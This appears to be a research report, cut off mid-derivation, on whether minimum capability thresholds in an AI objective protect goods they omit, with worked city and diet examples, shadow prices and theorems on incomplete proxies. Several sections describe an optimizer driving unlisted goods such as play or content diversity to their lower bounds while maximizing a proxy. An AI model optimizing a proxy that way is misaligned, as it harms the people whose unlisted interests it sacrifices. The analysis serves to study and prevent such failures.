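# Do minimum capability thresholds protect the goods they leave out when an AI system optimizes?

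## Capability thresholds and the ways to build them into an AI objective

A capability threshold is a minimum level of something a person is really able to do or be, such as living in good health or taking part in politics. Political philosophers developed the idea as a test of whether a society treats its members justly. Some writers on artificial intelligence have since adopted it as a limit on what AI systems may do to people. The thresholds could also be built into a system's objective, which would guarantee everyone a minimum level of each basic capability on a list and let the system pursue its other aims within those limits.

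Suppose such a system runs a city's services. It must keep residents' health, schooling and political participation above set minimums and, within those limits, run the city as cheaply as it can. Its instructions include nothing about play or quiet, but its decisions affect both, since playgrounds take up land and night-time deliveries are cheap but noisy.

One view is that the minimums also protect play and quiet. A plan extreme enough to wreck play and quiet would probably damage health or schooling too, and residents who are healthy, educated and politically active can protect the other goods themselves. The rival view is that the minimums shift losses onto play and quiet, because a system that must save money but isn't allowed to cut health will cut whatever no rule protects. Which view is right depends partly on how the minimums are written into the system's instructions, which can be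 done in at least four ways.

### Sen's freedoms and Nussbaum's list

The capability approach goes back to the economist Amartya Sen. In a 1979 lecture, he objected that measures of income and other resources count good things but leave out "what these good things do to human beings". Resources are a *proxy* for well-being, a simplified stand-in that planners use because they cannot write down or measure everything people value. *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning* (Lundgard, 2020) illustrates Sen's objection with a wheelchair user who buys a train ticket at a station without ramps. The proxy works for most passengers, but she has the resource and still cannot travel.

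Sen's alternative is to ask what people can do with what they have. A *functioning* is something a person actually does or is, such as being well fed; a *capability* is the real opportunity to achieve it. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, repeat the standard example of two people who eat equally little, one because he is fasting and the other because he is starving. Their functionings match. Only the first could have had dinner. (Engineers also speak of the "capabilities" of an AI model. Here the word always refers to people, and what a model can do goes by the name of model ability.)

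The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* entry explains that Sen declined to fix a list of the capabilities that count because he thought any list should stay open to revision. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements* that a theory of justice needs a definite set to protect, and she listed ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment.

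Nussbaum's list includes play but not quiet. The city's system has no instruction about either, because whoever wrote its instructions used only part of the list. A good can therefore be left out when a philosopher draws up the list or when an engineer turns it into targets. Research on AI in human-robot interaction has been similarly selective. *Human Capabilities as Guiding Lights for the Field of AI-HRI* (2021) found that most of the work it examined was not explicitly motivated by capabilities, and that the rest kept to a narrow set, such as preventing harm, social engagement, education and health.

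Nussbaum (2014) holds that citizens can claim each of the ten capabilities as a matter of justice "up to a specified threshold level". More of one capability cannot make up for too little of another, so excellent hospitals cannot compensate for the loss of the vote. Her reason is that the capabilities differ in kind and no single scale measures them all. Ratti and Graves remark that it is not clear how high the thresholds should be.

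Nussbaum wrote her list of ten capabilities for national constitutions, to be read by legislatures and courts. A city council bound by a constitution that doesn't mention noise still hears complaints about it, but an optimizer responds to noise only if its instructions make it count. Philosophers dispute whether lists of this kind are defensible at all, but Nussbaum deliberately left a great deal out of hers and never offered it as a full account of what is good in life. In *Creating Capabilities* (2011), she explains that her theory of justice avoids any comprehensive account of value because citizens of a free society disagree about such things.

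### Four designs

A *floor* is a capability threshold built into an AI objective. It sets a minimum level of a good that the optimizer must secure. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, use the word differently, for a minimum standard of conduct for AI models made up of competence, accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The *objective* is the quantity the system tries to maximize once it has met the floors, which in the city is money saved. A *listed good* has a floor. An *unlisted good*, such as play or quiet, matters to people but has no floor and is not part of the objective.

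Mathematicians often call a floor a "lower bound", but this report distinguishes the two. A *lower bound* here is the lowest level to which a good can physically fall. For example, a city cannot have fewer than zero playgrounds, whether or not there is a rule about it.

Write $x$ for a plan, $c_i(x)$ for the level of the $i$-th listed capability under that plan, $\theta_i$ for its floor and $U(x)$ for the objective. The simplest way to make a system care about capabilities is a *weighted sum*, which has no floors:

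$$\max_x \; \sum_i w_i\, c_i(x)$$

In an invented example with scores out of 100, one plan gives a city 90 for health, 80 for schooling and 10 for political participation, while another gives it 55 for each. With a weight of 1 on each score, the first plan wins by 180 to 165, although political life has almost disappeared. Raising the weight on participation above four thirds reverses the result, but a large enough gain in health under the first plan would reverse it again. Weights let a gain in one capability make up for a loss in another, which Nussbaum's thresholds are meant to rule out.

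*Constrained maximization* takes the capabilities out of the objective and turns them into limits:

$$\max_x \; U(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad c_i(x) \ge \theta_i \ \text{for every } i$$

With every floor at 50, the system rejects the lopsided plan, however much money it saves. It ranks plans that meet every floor by $U$ alone, so health at 95 counts no more than health at 50 unless the extra health also saves money.

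A third design gives the floors *lexical priority*, which means that no gain in a lower-ranked aim can justify any shortfall in a higher-ranked one. The system first minimizes shortfalls below the floors, then picks the plan with the highest $U$ among those that tie for the smallest shortfalls. People easily confuse this with constrained maximization because, when some plan meets every floor, both designs pick the plan with the highest $U$ from the same set.

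Constrained maximization and the lexical design behave differently when the floors can't all be met. Suppose a flood leaves the city unable to fund all three. Constrained maximization then has no solution, and an engineer has to add something before the system can act. The lexical design still works, and it puts reducing the shortfalls ahead of every other use of the money. But it needs a rule for comparing a shortfall in health with one in schooling, which reintroduces some of the weighted sum.

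They also differ under uncertainty. If no plan makes a floor perfectly safe, a strict lexical rule directs the system to keep pursuing tiny reductions in risk, and $U$ may never affect its choices. Engineers who use constrained maximization usually accept a floor that holds on average or with some stated probability. This is more practical, but it is a weaker guarantee for the person who ends up below the floor.

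The last design is *floors alone*. Any plan that meets every floor is acceptable, and nothing ranks the acceptable plans. This design has a counterpart in sufficientarianism, the family of views on which justice requires that people have enough. *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (2026) describes a simple rule that classifies distributions as sufficient or insufficient. An insufficient result signals that someone should consider a remedy. Many sufficientarians also endorse the Negative Thesis, that there is no need to redistribute among people who are all at or above the threshold.

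A committee can stop there, but a machine has to carry out one particular plan, so it needs some way to break the tie. If it takes the cheapest acceptable plan, floors alone becomes constrained maximization with $U$ equal to minus the cost. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, what happens to the playgrounds depends on the order of the search, which is an odd basis for the decision. Only the second method is *satisficing*, which means stopping at a good enough outcome instead of seeking the best one.

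### What existing proposals have in mind

Few people who write about capabilities defend the weighted sum. Lundgard holds that a capability measure must have several values and cannot be reduced to one number. *Envisioning Communities* (2021), which applies the capability approach to AI for social good, likewise contrasts it with the utilitarian practice of maximizing a single function, partly because such a function tends to favor the majority. This is a good reason to keep the capabilities separate, but it does not settle how a system should choose between a plan that is better for health and one that is better for schooling. Lundgard proposes putting capability measures into practice through a participatory and democratic process, which leaves the choice with people.

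Ratti and Graves also rely on people to judge an AI tool by its effect on capabilities. Their main proposal is an audit in which developers document how they built the tool, software flags the passages that bear on users' circumstances, and the company's own ethicists or social scientists examine those passages and then discuss design changes with the developers. Ratti and Graves mention optimization only in passing, in an example about choosing which diabetic patients should receive delivered meals. They suggest a form of constrained maximization, in which thresholds could usefully constrain the problem, for instance by ensuring that everyone has access to one nutritious meal a day.

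The fully worked version comes from research on language models, where the floors apply to qualities of an answer rather than to human capabilities. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) presents SITAlign, a method that steers a model as it generates text. At each step, the method maximizes the expected score for a primary quality such as helpfulness, with a penalty for straying too far from the original model, while keeping the expected scores for secondary qualities such as harmlessness at or above a minimum. The paper contrasts this with earlier methods that combine every quality in a weighted sum.

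The SITAlign paper justifies its minimum for harmlessness with a small experiment. A scoring model rated answers for harmlessness on a scale from −36 to 0, and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers at −12 or above to be harmless, so the paper sees little point in pushing the score higher. With a harmlessness minimum in place, SITAlign beat the leading multi-objective method by 22.3% in GPT-4's comparisons of helpfulness. This result calls for some caution because GPT-4 also helped to justify the minimum. The paper calls the method satisficing, but it satisfices only on the secondary qualities and still maximizes helpfulness.

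The most developed formal treatment of capabilities themselves comes from London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*. For each person $i$ they define a set $Q_i$ of all the ways of living open to that person, given her resources, her characteristics and the society around her. A function $r$ converts a way of living $b$ into her levels of the basic capabilities, ten numbers if one uses Nussbaum's list, and a vector $\theta_i$ holds the ten minimums. Her *real freedom* is the part of $Q_i$ that clears them:

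$$Q_i^* = \{\, b \in Q_i : r(b) \succeq \theta_i \,\}$$

A single way of living has to meet all ten minimums at once. Someone who could be healthy or educated, but never both, has no real freedom in this sense. The minimums may vary with a person's characteristics, because a profound disability can prevent someone from reaching some levels.

London and Heidari then state two conditions that any permissible interaction with an AI system must meet. First, it must not leave $Q_i^*$ empty. They admit that this condition is weak, since it allows the system to remove many options as long as one acceptable way of living survives. Second, for every best available life the person had before the interaction, judged by the considered goals of her own life plan, she must afterwards have one at least as good on each of those goals.

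London and Heidari give the example of a writer who values quiet time alone. If the city's system fills her street with night deliveries, she may stay above all ten minimums, which satisfies the first condition. But the system violates the second condition if quiet is part of her idea of a good life and nothing as good replaces it. London and Heidari therefore do not rely on thresholds to protect what the list omits. The resulting rule is very demanding. Applied to a whole city, it would forbid most changes to the budget, since almost any reallocation rules out somebody's favourite plan.

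Of the four designs, lexical priority is the closest to London and Heidari's framework. The largest benefits in the framework are those that lift a person over a minimum, and once she is above every minimum, benefits are measured by her life plans. But the second stage has no $U$, because a life plan has several dimensions and the model leaves two plans unranked when each is better than the other in some respect. The framework also judges dealings with one person at a time and gives no rule for dividing a budget among many. London and Heidari add that they do not currently intend the model to be coded and compliance with it automated, so building the city's system on it would go against their advice.

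Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, stays further from any particular design. He compares several things an AI system might align with, from a user's instructions to moral values, and discusses capabilities as a way to measure a person's interests. He treats not acting against those interests, alongside safety, as a rough "boundary condition" on acceptable AI development. This condition resembles a floor, though he does not say what a system should maximize inside it, if anything. He mentions satisficing as a possible partial remedy for the dangers of strong optimization. For making a learning system respect rights, he thinks constrained optimization is perhaps the most promising method, but notes that programmers must specify the constraints completely in advance and that systems tend to respect them only approximately. The first reservation applies directly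 to quiet, which has no protection if nobody thought of it beforehand.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, come closest to proposing an objective made only of minimum thresholds. They want AI to satisfice, by which they mean meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another, without pursuing any single objective to the extreme. But they explicitly deny that this amounts to finding any feasible plan or stopping once the minimums are met. Their model is the Doughnut, economist Kate Raworth's diagram of a ring with minimum social standards on its inner edge and limits on environmental damage on its outer edge. They suggest giving AI the task of getting humanity into the ring, but they leave open how to rank the outcomes inside it. A world with playgrounds and a world without them could both lie within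 the ring, so an AI system with that task would need another rule to choose between them.

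## What constrained optimization does to listed and unlisted goods

Maximizing an objective is the obvious way to choose among plans that meet every floor. Economists studied this rule in a diet problem long before anyone proposed it for AI. In *The Cost of Subsistence*, Stigler (1945) asked how little money would buy the calories, protein, minerals and vitamins that nutritionists considered adequate. Each nutrient has a floor, the objective is to save money, and taste is an unlisted good. His diet for a moderately active man cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices and consisted of wheat flour, evaporated milk, cabbage, spinach and dried navy beans. Stigler had no method for finding the exact optimum. In *The Diet Problem*, Dantzig (1990) recalls that nine clerks with desk calculators found it in 1947, after a total of about 120 working days, and that it was 24 cents cheaper.

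The diet meets every minimum, but few people would want to eat it for a year. It isn't obvious that the minimums cause the problem, and the same doubt applies to a city that sets minimums for health and schooling and ends up with no playgrounds.

### Shadow prices

Suppose a system has found the best plan $x^*$ under constrained maximization, with objective $U$, listed goods $c_i$ and floors $\theta_i$ as before. The *slack* of a floor is the amount by which the good exceeds it, $c_i(x^*) - \theta_i$. Under fairly mild assumptions, each floor then has a number $\lambda_i$ such that

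$$
\begin{aligned}
c_i(x^*) &\ge \theta_i \\
\lambda_i &\ge 0 \\
\lambda_i\,\bigl(c_i(x^*) - \theta_i\bigr) &= 0 \\
\nabla U(x^*) + \sum_i \lambda_i \nabla c_i(x^*) &= 0
\end{aligned}
$$

These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions. Kuhn and Tucker published them in *Nonlinear Programming* in 1951, but William Karush had already produced the same result in his 1939 master's thesis (Cottle, 2012).

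The symbol $\nabla$ is the rate of change in each direction the plan could move. The last line means that any small change that raises the objective must lower some listed good, and that the gain and the loss cancel out when each good is weighted by $\lambda_i$.

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, show that $\lambda_i$ is also the rate at which the objective improves as the floor loosens. Cheng, in *CSE203B Convex Optimization*, calls this rate by its common name, the *shadow price*. If the floor on schooling has a shadow price of 3, lowering the floor by a small amount improves the objective by three times that amount.

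The third line is *complementary slackness*: a floor's shadow price times its slack is zero. A floor with a positive price is binding, and the good sits exactly at its minimum. A good that sits above its minimum has a slack floor with a price of zero, so the city would gain nothing by lowering that floor a little. (Both numbers can be zero at once, when the best plan happens to touch a floor that isn't holding it back.)

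So the worry that an optimizer will deliver exactly the minimum is correct for every binding floor. A listed good rises above its floor only if the extra amount helps the objective, or is at least a side effect of something that does. Locks (1980), in *The "Stigler Gap"*, found both binding and non-binding floors in a least-cost diet based on supermarket prices in Stillwater, Oklahoma. Calories were at the minimum he allowed, while vitamins A and C were above theirs. Locks counted only whole servings, which the conditions above don't strictly cover, but the pattern is the same.

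None of the four lines contains a term for play or quiet, so their levels under the best plan are side effects of decisions about other things.

Kuhn and Tucker proved that when the objective and the listed goods have no increasing returns, the best plan under the floors also maximizes $U + \sum_i \lambda_i c_i$, a weighted sum with the shadow prices as weights. The engineer chooses the floors instead of the weights, which circumstances determine. If a flood makes schooling harder to provide, the weight on schooling rises without anyone changing the instructions, while the weight on play, which has no floor, stays at zero.

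The mild assumptions can fail. Kuhn and Tucker describe a region that narrows to a sharp cusp, where the best point is obvious but no set of multipliers (weights on the constraints) satisfies the conditions. For convex problems, Boyd and Vandenberghe rule this out by requiring that some plan exceed every floor, though linear floors need only be met. A city that can only just meet its floors may not pass this test, and its engineers might then have no reliable estimate of how much relaxing each floor would improve the result.

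### Why linear problems end at corners

A problem is linear if every extra unit of a good costs the same as the last and adds the same amount to the objective. If moving one unit of money from play to output improves the objective, moving another improves it just as much, so the system continues until it reaches a limit. It then moves along that limit for as long as doing so helps, until it meets another. It finishes at a corner, a point where enough limits meet that no remaining move is an improvement. Two corners can tie, in which case the points between them are equally good.

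*Least-cost diets to teach optimization and consumer behavior* (Wallingford and Masters, 2025) gives an example in which a woman needs at least 18 milligrams of iron and 700 micrograms of vitamin A a day and can buy only black beans and butternut squash. The cheapest diet that meets both requirements is 6.30 servings of beans and 0.94 of squash, for $2.75. It supplies exactly the minimum of each nutrient. The example sets no minimum for energy at this stage, and the diet provides less than half of the calories she needs.

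Suppose a city divides 100 units of resources evenly among health, schooling, political participation, play and economic output. One unit of resources produces one unit of any of these goods. The system maximizes only economic output, subject to a floor of 15 units each for health, schooling and participation.

The system cuts each of the three listed goods from 20 to its floor of 15, cuts play to zero and raises output to 55. Each floor binds with a shadow price of 1, because lowering it by one unit would raise output by one unit. Play has no such floor, so it falls until it reaches zero, the lowest value it can take.

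Play ends at zero with or without the floors. Without them, the system puts all 100 units into output. The floors secure 45 units for health, schooling and participation, and all of these come from output, which falls to 55. If the council raised all three floors to 20, output would fall to 40 and play would stay at zero. Play disappears because the objective gives it no value and the optimizer is strong enough to act on that. Theorems about incomplete objectives extend this result to many other problems.

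Floors can also make the system spend 15 on health, which no weight can do. If the engineer drops the floors and adds health to the objective with a weight of 0.99, the system spends nothing on health. With a weight of 1.01, it spends everything on health.

Under the design with floors alone, a system that picks the cheapest acceptable plan spends 45 units and stops. It buys no play either, but the other 55 units are still in the treasury, and the council can build playgrounds with them. This is a large practical advantage for the unlisted goods over a system that turns every spare unit into output.

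The least-cost diets resemble this linear city. Without nutrient floors the cheapest diet is no food at all, so the floors can't have made Stigler's diet so dull. Locks calculated the cost of protecting taste as well. His cheapest nutritious diet cost 52 cents a day and included both white and brown sugar at every meal. When he added palatability rules, such as a minimum gap between servings of the same food and a serving of milk with every bowl of cereal, the diet grew from 20 foods to 68 and its cost rose to $1.15 a day.

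### When floors push the loss elsewhere

Some nonlinear problems also end at corners. Operations Research Models and Methods' *Optimize*, a guide to a spreadsheet tool, demonstrates this with a bowl-shaped function of three variables, each confined to a fixed range. The tool stopped in the interior, near the bottom of the bowl, when it minimized the function, but went to a corner when it maximized it. A second maximization from another random starting point reached a better corner. In a city with increasing returns, the system likewise concentrates its spending, and which services disappear may depend on where the search began.

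Costs that rise with the size of a cut have the opposite effect. Suppose the council must take 30 units from health, schooling, participation and play, which have 20 units each. The easy savings come first and each further one is harder to find, so the cost of a cut grows with its square. The system minimizes the total cost,

$$\min_{d}\; \sum_{i=1}^{4} d_i^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{4} d_i = 30,$$

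where $d_i$ is the cut to good $i$. The formula includes the trouble of closing playgrounds but not their value to children.

Without floors, the system cuts each of the four goods from 20 to 12.5. It doesn't cut play further because that would do more harm than spreading the cuts across the goods. With floors of 16 on health, schooling and participation, each of those three can lose only 4. That accounts for 12 of the 30 units to be cut, so the other 18 come from play, which ends at 2 instead of 12.5. The goods total 50 units either way, but with floors most of the loss falls on play.

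The shadow price of each floor is 28. At the margin, a unit cut from play costs $2 \times 18 = 36$ and a unit cut from schooling costs $2 \times 4 = 8$, so moving a little of the cut from play to schooling would save 28 per unit if the floor allowed it. Lowering the schooling floor by a whole unit saves only 26, because the gap between the two marginal costs narrows as the cut moves. Boyd and Vandenberghe prove more generally that, in problems where shadow prices exist, loosening a limit never saves more than its shadow price times the amount loosened.

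The number of floors matters a great deal:

| Goods with a floor of 16 | Cut to each good with a floor | Cut to each good without one | Shadow price of each floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 7.5 | – |
| One | 4 | 8.7 | 9.3 |
| Two | 4 | 11 | 14 |
| Three | 4 | 18 | 28 |
| Four | No plan meets the floors | – | – |

In this example, the last good left off the list loses the most, which suggests that a nearly complete list can still be unsafe. The loss also depends on how high the floors are. Floors of 12 would change nothing, since the even cut already leaves every good at 12.5. Above 12.5, raising all three floors by one unit reduces play by three units, until none is left when the floors reach about 16.7.

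The effect also occurs when costs are constant. Suppose the problem is linear, so that each unit cut from health costs 1, from schooling 2, from participation 3 and from play 4, however deep the cut. Without floors, the system takes 20 units from health and 10 from schooling, and play keeps all of its 20. With the same three floors, play again ends at 2, so the floors do it more damage than before. The amount of damage depends on how much of play the optimizer would have spared without the floors.

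Dantzig encountered a version of this in the early 1950s, when he let a computer at the RAND Corporation choose his diet. The program kept him under 1,500 calories a day and maximized fullness, which he approximated as the weight of the food minus its water. It first recommended 500 gallons of vinegar, because his data listed vinegar as containing no water. After he removed vinegar, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day. The official requirements set no limit on salt because, his doctor explained, most people had enough sense not to eat too much of it.

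After Dantzig capped the cubes at three, the next menu included two pounds of bran a day. He capped the bran, and the program replaced it with two pounds of blackstrap molasses. He set caps on foods, not floors, but the two work in the same way, since a floor of 16 on schooling is a cap of 4 on cuts to it. This is an anecdote he told decades later, and the molasses was at least a food with similar nutrients. Still, each new cap fixed one problem and exposed another that he hadn't noticed, and the city's floors affect play in roughly the same way.

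The loss can move only to a good that shares resources with the listed ones. If the playgrounds run on a lottery grant that the council may not spend on anything else, closing them contributes nothing to the 30 units, and a floor on schooling cannot harm them through the budget. But the council then cannot meet all three floors, because health, schooling and participation can provide only 12 of the 30 units between them, and the rest had to come from play.

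### Goods that depend on one another

In the earlier example of the city that maximizes output, schooling might depend on play. If schooling cannot reach 15 unless play is at least 5, perhaps because children who never play learn badly, the system chooses 15 each for health, schooling and participation, 5 for play and 50 for output. Play still has no floor of its own, but the floor on schooling keeps it at 5. This dependence is the basis for the hope that any plan extreme enough to wreck play would damage schooling too.

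The schooling floor gives play some protection, but not much. Play falls to a quarter of its original level, which is exactly what schooling requires, and stays there only as long as schooling depends on it. If each unit of schooling needs a third of a unit of play, the shadow price of the schooling floor rises from 1 to 4/3. The city then has more to gain from a substitute for play, such as tutoring software that works for children who never go outside. Once the system finds a substitute, play goes back to zero.

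The bean and squash diet contains a link of this kind. The problem sets no energy requirement, yet the diet supplies 878 of the 2,330 calories she needs because beans contain calories as well as iron. If the shop also sells corn flour, which provides iron more cheaply than beans do, the cheapest way to meet the same two floors supplies about 2,650 calories at Wallingford and Masters's prices, somewhat more than she needs. The diet supplies the right amount of energy only when Wallingford and Masters require it to equal 2,330 calories. It then consists of 4.82 servings of corn flour, 1.14 of beans and 0.94 of squash, and costs $2.48.

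Links between goods can also harm an unlisted good. If the cheapest site for a new clinic is a playground, the system may build there to meet the health threshold, removing a place to play that it might otherwise have left alone.

Floors therefore concentrate losses on an unlisted good only when it competes with the listed ones for something scarce and the optimizer was at least partly sparing it before the floors were added. Links between goods then soften the loss or make it worse. A real city probably meets both conditions often, since its services share a budget and deep cuts tend to be harder than shallow ones. Adding floors does the least extra harm when the optimizer is powerful enough to push every unlisted good to zero without them, but in that case those goods are lost anyway.

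### Aiming above the floor

All of these examples assume that the system controls each good perfectly. In practice some goods come in lumps, and a school that needs 3.2 teachers has to hire four. Outcomes also vary for reasons that no plan controls. Suppose that schooling has a floor of 15 and that results scatter around the planned level in a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. If the floor has to hold only on average, the system aims at 15 and falls short half the time. If it must hold with 95% probability, the system has to aim higher:

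$$15 + 1.645 \times 2 \approx 18.3$$

The typical result is now well above the minimum, so it is no longer accurate to say that people receive "exactly the minimum". But the constraint still binds. The system provides exactly the required 95% assurance, so one result in twenty falls below 15.

When there are several floors, the probability that all of them hold is lower than the probability that any one does. If three floors each hold with 95% probability and their failures are independent, all three hold together only 86% of the time. With ten floors, one for each of Nussbaum's capabilities, all hold together about 60% of the time. To hold all three floors together with 95% probability, the system would have to aim at about 19.2 for each. Real services would need still larger margins, because a normal distribution understates their risk of occasional disasters.

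These margins use resources. In the city that maximizes output, aiming for 18.3 on all three listed goods lowers output from 55 to about 45 and leaves play at zero. In the city that has to cut 30 units, the margins reduce play. Even a standard deviation of 0.3 raises the target from 16 to about 16.5 and leaves play at 0.5 instead of 2. With a standard deviation of 2, no plan meets the target.

Better forecasting shrinks the margins. If the standard deviation of schooling falls from 2 to 1, the target falls from 18.3 to 16.6, so the average pupil gets less schooling because the system is more accurate. The output-maximizing city uses the freed resources for output, while the city that has to make cuts returns them to play.

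## Theorems about objectives that omit part of what matters

In the linear city, play fell to zero because the objective gave it no value. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the general pattern in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). When a system optimizes a function of $n$ variables but its objective depends on only $k$ of them, it will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable.

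Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, makes a stronger claim. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities, and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the expected value of the future. For example, a future optimized without boredom could repeat one pleasant experience forever. On this view, human value is *fragile*, meaning that optimizing hard for all but one of its dimensions would leave little of value.

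Russell says only that the omitted variables often go to extremes and that the result may be bad. Yudkowsky's view implies that even a nearly complete list of what matters is dangerous. Neither offers a proof, but several later papers give conditions under which versions of the two claims are true.

### A proxy that covers only some attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe a state of the world by $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each *attribute* that people care about. *True utility* $U(s)$ measures everything they care about and rises with every attribute, so a bad thing such as noise must be represented by its opposite, quiet. A cost function $C$ also rises with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if $C(s) \le 0$. Each attribute has a lower bound $b_i$.

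The designers cannot write down $U$, so they give the system a proxy $\tilde U$ that depends on only some of the attributes and increases with each of them. The system then changes the world until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing about how it gets there.

Their Theorem 1 holds that if this process settles at some state $s^*$, every attribute that the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. The proof is an exchange argument. Suppose that some omitted attribute $k$ were still above its lower bound at $s^*$. The system could lower it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The proxy would not change, because it does not depend on $k$, but the state would now cost less. The system could spend the saving on raising some included attribute $j$ by a small amount $\delta$:

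$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon\, e_k + \delta\, e_j$$

Here $e_k$ and $e_j$ stand for one unit of each attribute. Since $C$ is continuous, the new state is feasible if $\delta$ is small enough, and its proxy utility is higher than that of $s^*$. So $s^*$ did not maximize the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the process had settled there. The same exchange is possible as long as any omitted attribute can still be reduced.

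Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and add that the final state may not be bad. If residents of the linear city cared only about the total, they would be as satisfied with 100 units of output and nothing else as with any other mix. Theorem 1 establishes where the omitted attributes end up, but showing that this outcome is bad for anyone requires a further assumption.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main example is a system that recommends content to users. True utility is the sum of its scores on four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers choose a proxy made of revenue and engagement quality. In the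 plotted results, true utility rose at first, leveled off and then fell quickly. It eventually fell below its starting level whichever two attributes were in the proxy.

An example with invented starting scores shows why the curve has this shape. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. As the system raises the first pair and lets the second pair fall, the total rises to its maximum of 20, when all four scores are 5. But the proxy can still increase, so the system continues until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero, which brings the total down to 14.1.

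The example doesn't quite fit the model, because a squared score grows as the score moves away from zero in either direction. Pushing diversity below zero would use attention instead of freeing it, so the system would stop at zero even if diversity could fall to −50. This proxy still causes a loss, but the total can never end below 14.1.

### When the loss has no limit

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, uses a smaller example in which the loss can grow without limit. There are two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and true utility is $x + y$. Neither can fall below zero, and a state is affordable if

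$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Each extra unit of happiness takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best achievable state has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, because beauty is hard to measure, the system ends with no beauty and a total of about 4.25.

Suppose that beauty could fall to −10, which would mean a very ugly world. The system would give up ten more units of beauty to gain 0.07 of a unit of happiness, and the total would drop to about −5.7. With a lower bound of −100, the total would drop to about −95.7. The system makes these trades because the proxy counts the small gain in happiness but not the much larger loss of beauty.

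Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 gives the exact condition under which this can happen. For every utility level $u$, however low, the set of states that are achievable with the available resources and at least as good as $u$, ignoring the lower bounds, must be *compact*. A compact set includes its own edges and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Pushing the world far enough in any direction therefore makes it either unachievable with those resources or worse than $u$.

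According to the theorem, this condition holds if and only if every incomplete proxy is dangerous in the following sense: for any $u$ and any attribute the proxy omits, true utility ends at or below $u$ if that attribute's lower bound is low enough.

The condition usually holds when attributes give diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the *sensitivity* of an attribute as the extra utility from devoting one more unit of resources to it. If sensitivity falls toward zero as an attribute grows, trades that were worthwhile at first eventually become harmful, and a system optimizing a fixed proxy keeps making them. This is partly why they recommend revising the proxy as the world changes.

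Compactness fails when one good can make up for the loss of another without limit. In a second example from Neth, utility is $x + 2y$, the two goods together cannot exceed 5, and the proxy counts only $y$. Every unit moved from $x$ to $y$ raises true utility by 1. The system therefore leaves people better off when it drives $x$ to its lower bound, as Theorem 1 implies it will.

### Balance instead of compactness

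Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail, partly because it is too weak. The happiness and beauty example satisfies it, yet if the world starts at $(2, 2)$, maximizing happiness raises the total slightly, from 4 to 4.25. The loss of beauty is limited because beauty cannot fall below zero. Theorem 2 shows how much harm would result if lower bounds were low enough, but in practice they may not be.

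Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function that has a lower bound. If no state is worse than some level $u$, the states at least as good as $u$ are all the feasible states, and these extend downward without limit. Neth shows this by passing $x + y$ through an S-shaped curve that keeps every value between 0 and 1. The new function ranks all states in the same order as the old one, and the proxy leads to the same corner, but compactness now fails.

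Neth proposes two replacements. One, *Minimal Balance*, requires that in any feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one omitted attribute is above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, maximizing the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. Neth compares the attributes to people with a stake in how a fixed budget is divided. A good settlement would give something to at least one of the people excluded from the bargaining.

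*Actual Balance* compares the outcome with the present. It requires that at least one omitted attribute is now above its lower bound, and that letting it fall to that bound would leave people worse off than they are now, whatever they gained in other attributes. If this condition holds, maximizing the proxy must eventually do more harm than leaving the world alone. Neth's example is an academic department that rewards its members for the number of papers they publish. The department may gain from many more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of papers would make up for a total loss of significance.

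The happiness and beauty example always satisfies Minimal Balance. It satisfies Actual Balance if the world starts at $(3, 3)$, with a total of 6, but not if it starts at $(2, 2)$. Neth measures the damage in two ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the shortfall from the best state, which is 2.40 here. *Actual proxy loss* is the shortfall from the starting state. It is 1.75 if the world starts at $(3, 3)$ and −0.25, a gain, if it starts at $(2, 2)$.

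The balance conditions also require less precision about value than compactness does. Minimal Balance needs only a view about which states are best, and Actual Balance needs a ranking. Compressing utility into a narrower range affects neither condition.

Given Theorem 1, though, Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion that a proxy will do harm in the end. Under the theorem, the omitted attribute goes to its lower bound, and Actual Balance is the condition that people are worse off there. Neth has still located the disagreement. Anyone who accepts the conclusion has to believe that some omitted good matters so much that no gain in the other goods could make up for losing all of it. That is easy to believe about play but harder to believe about the variety of street furniture.

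Neth also acknowledges that these results are about the long run. They don't establish how quickly the omitted attributes fall, so they don't rule out a proxy that does good for years.

### Adding floors to the model

Theorem 1 does not directly cover a system with floors, because it assumes that more of any attribute in the proxy always raises the proxy's value. With a floor on schooling, more schooling raises that value only up to the minimum. Neither paper considers this case, so the extension that follows is this report's own derivation.

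Keep the same cost function and lower bounds. Let the objective rise with one good, $m$, and depend on nothing else. Give each listed good $i$ a floor $\theta_i$ at or above its lower bound, and give the unlisted goods none. If $s^*$ is the best plan that meets the floors, then

$$
\begin{aligned}
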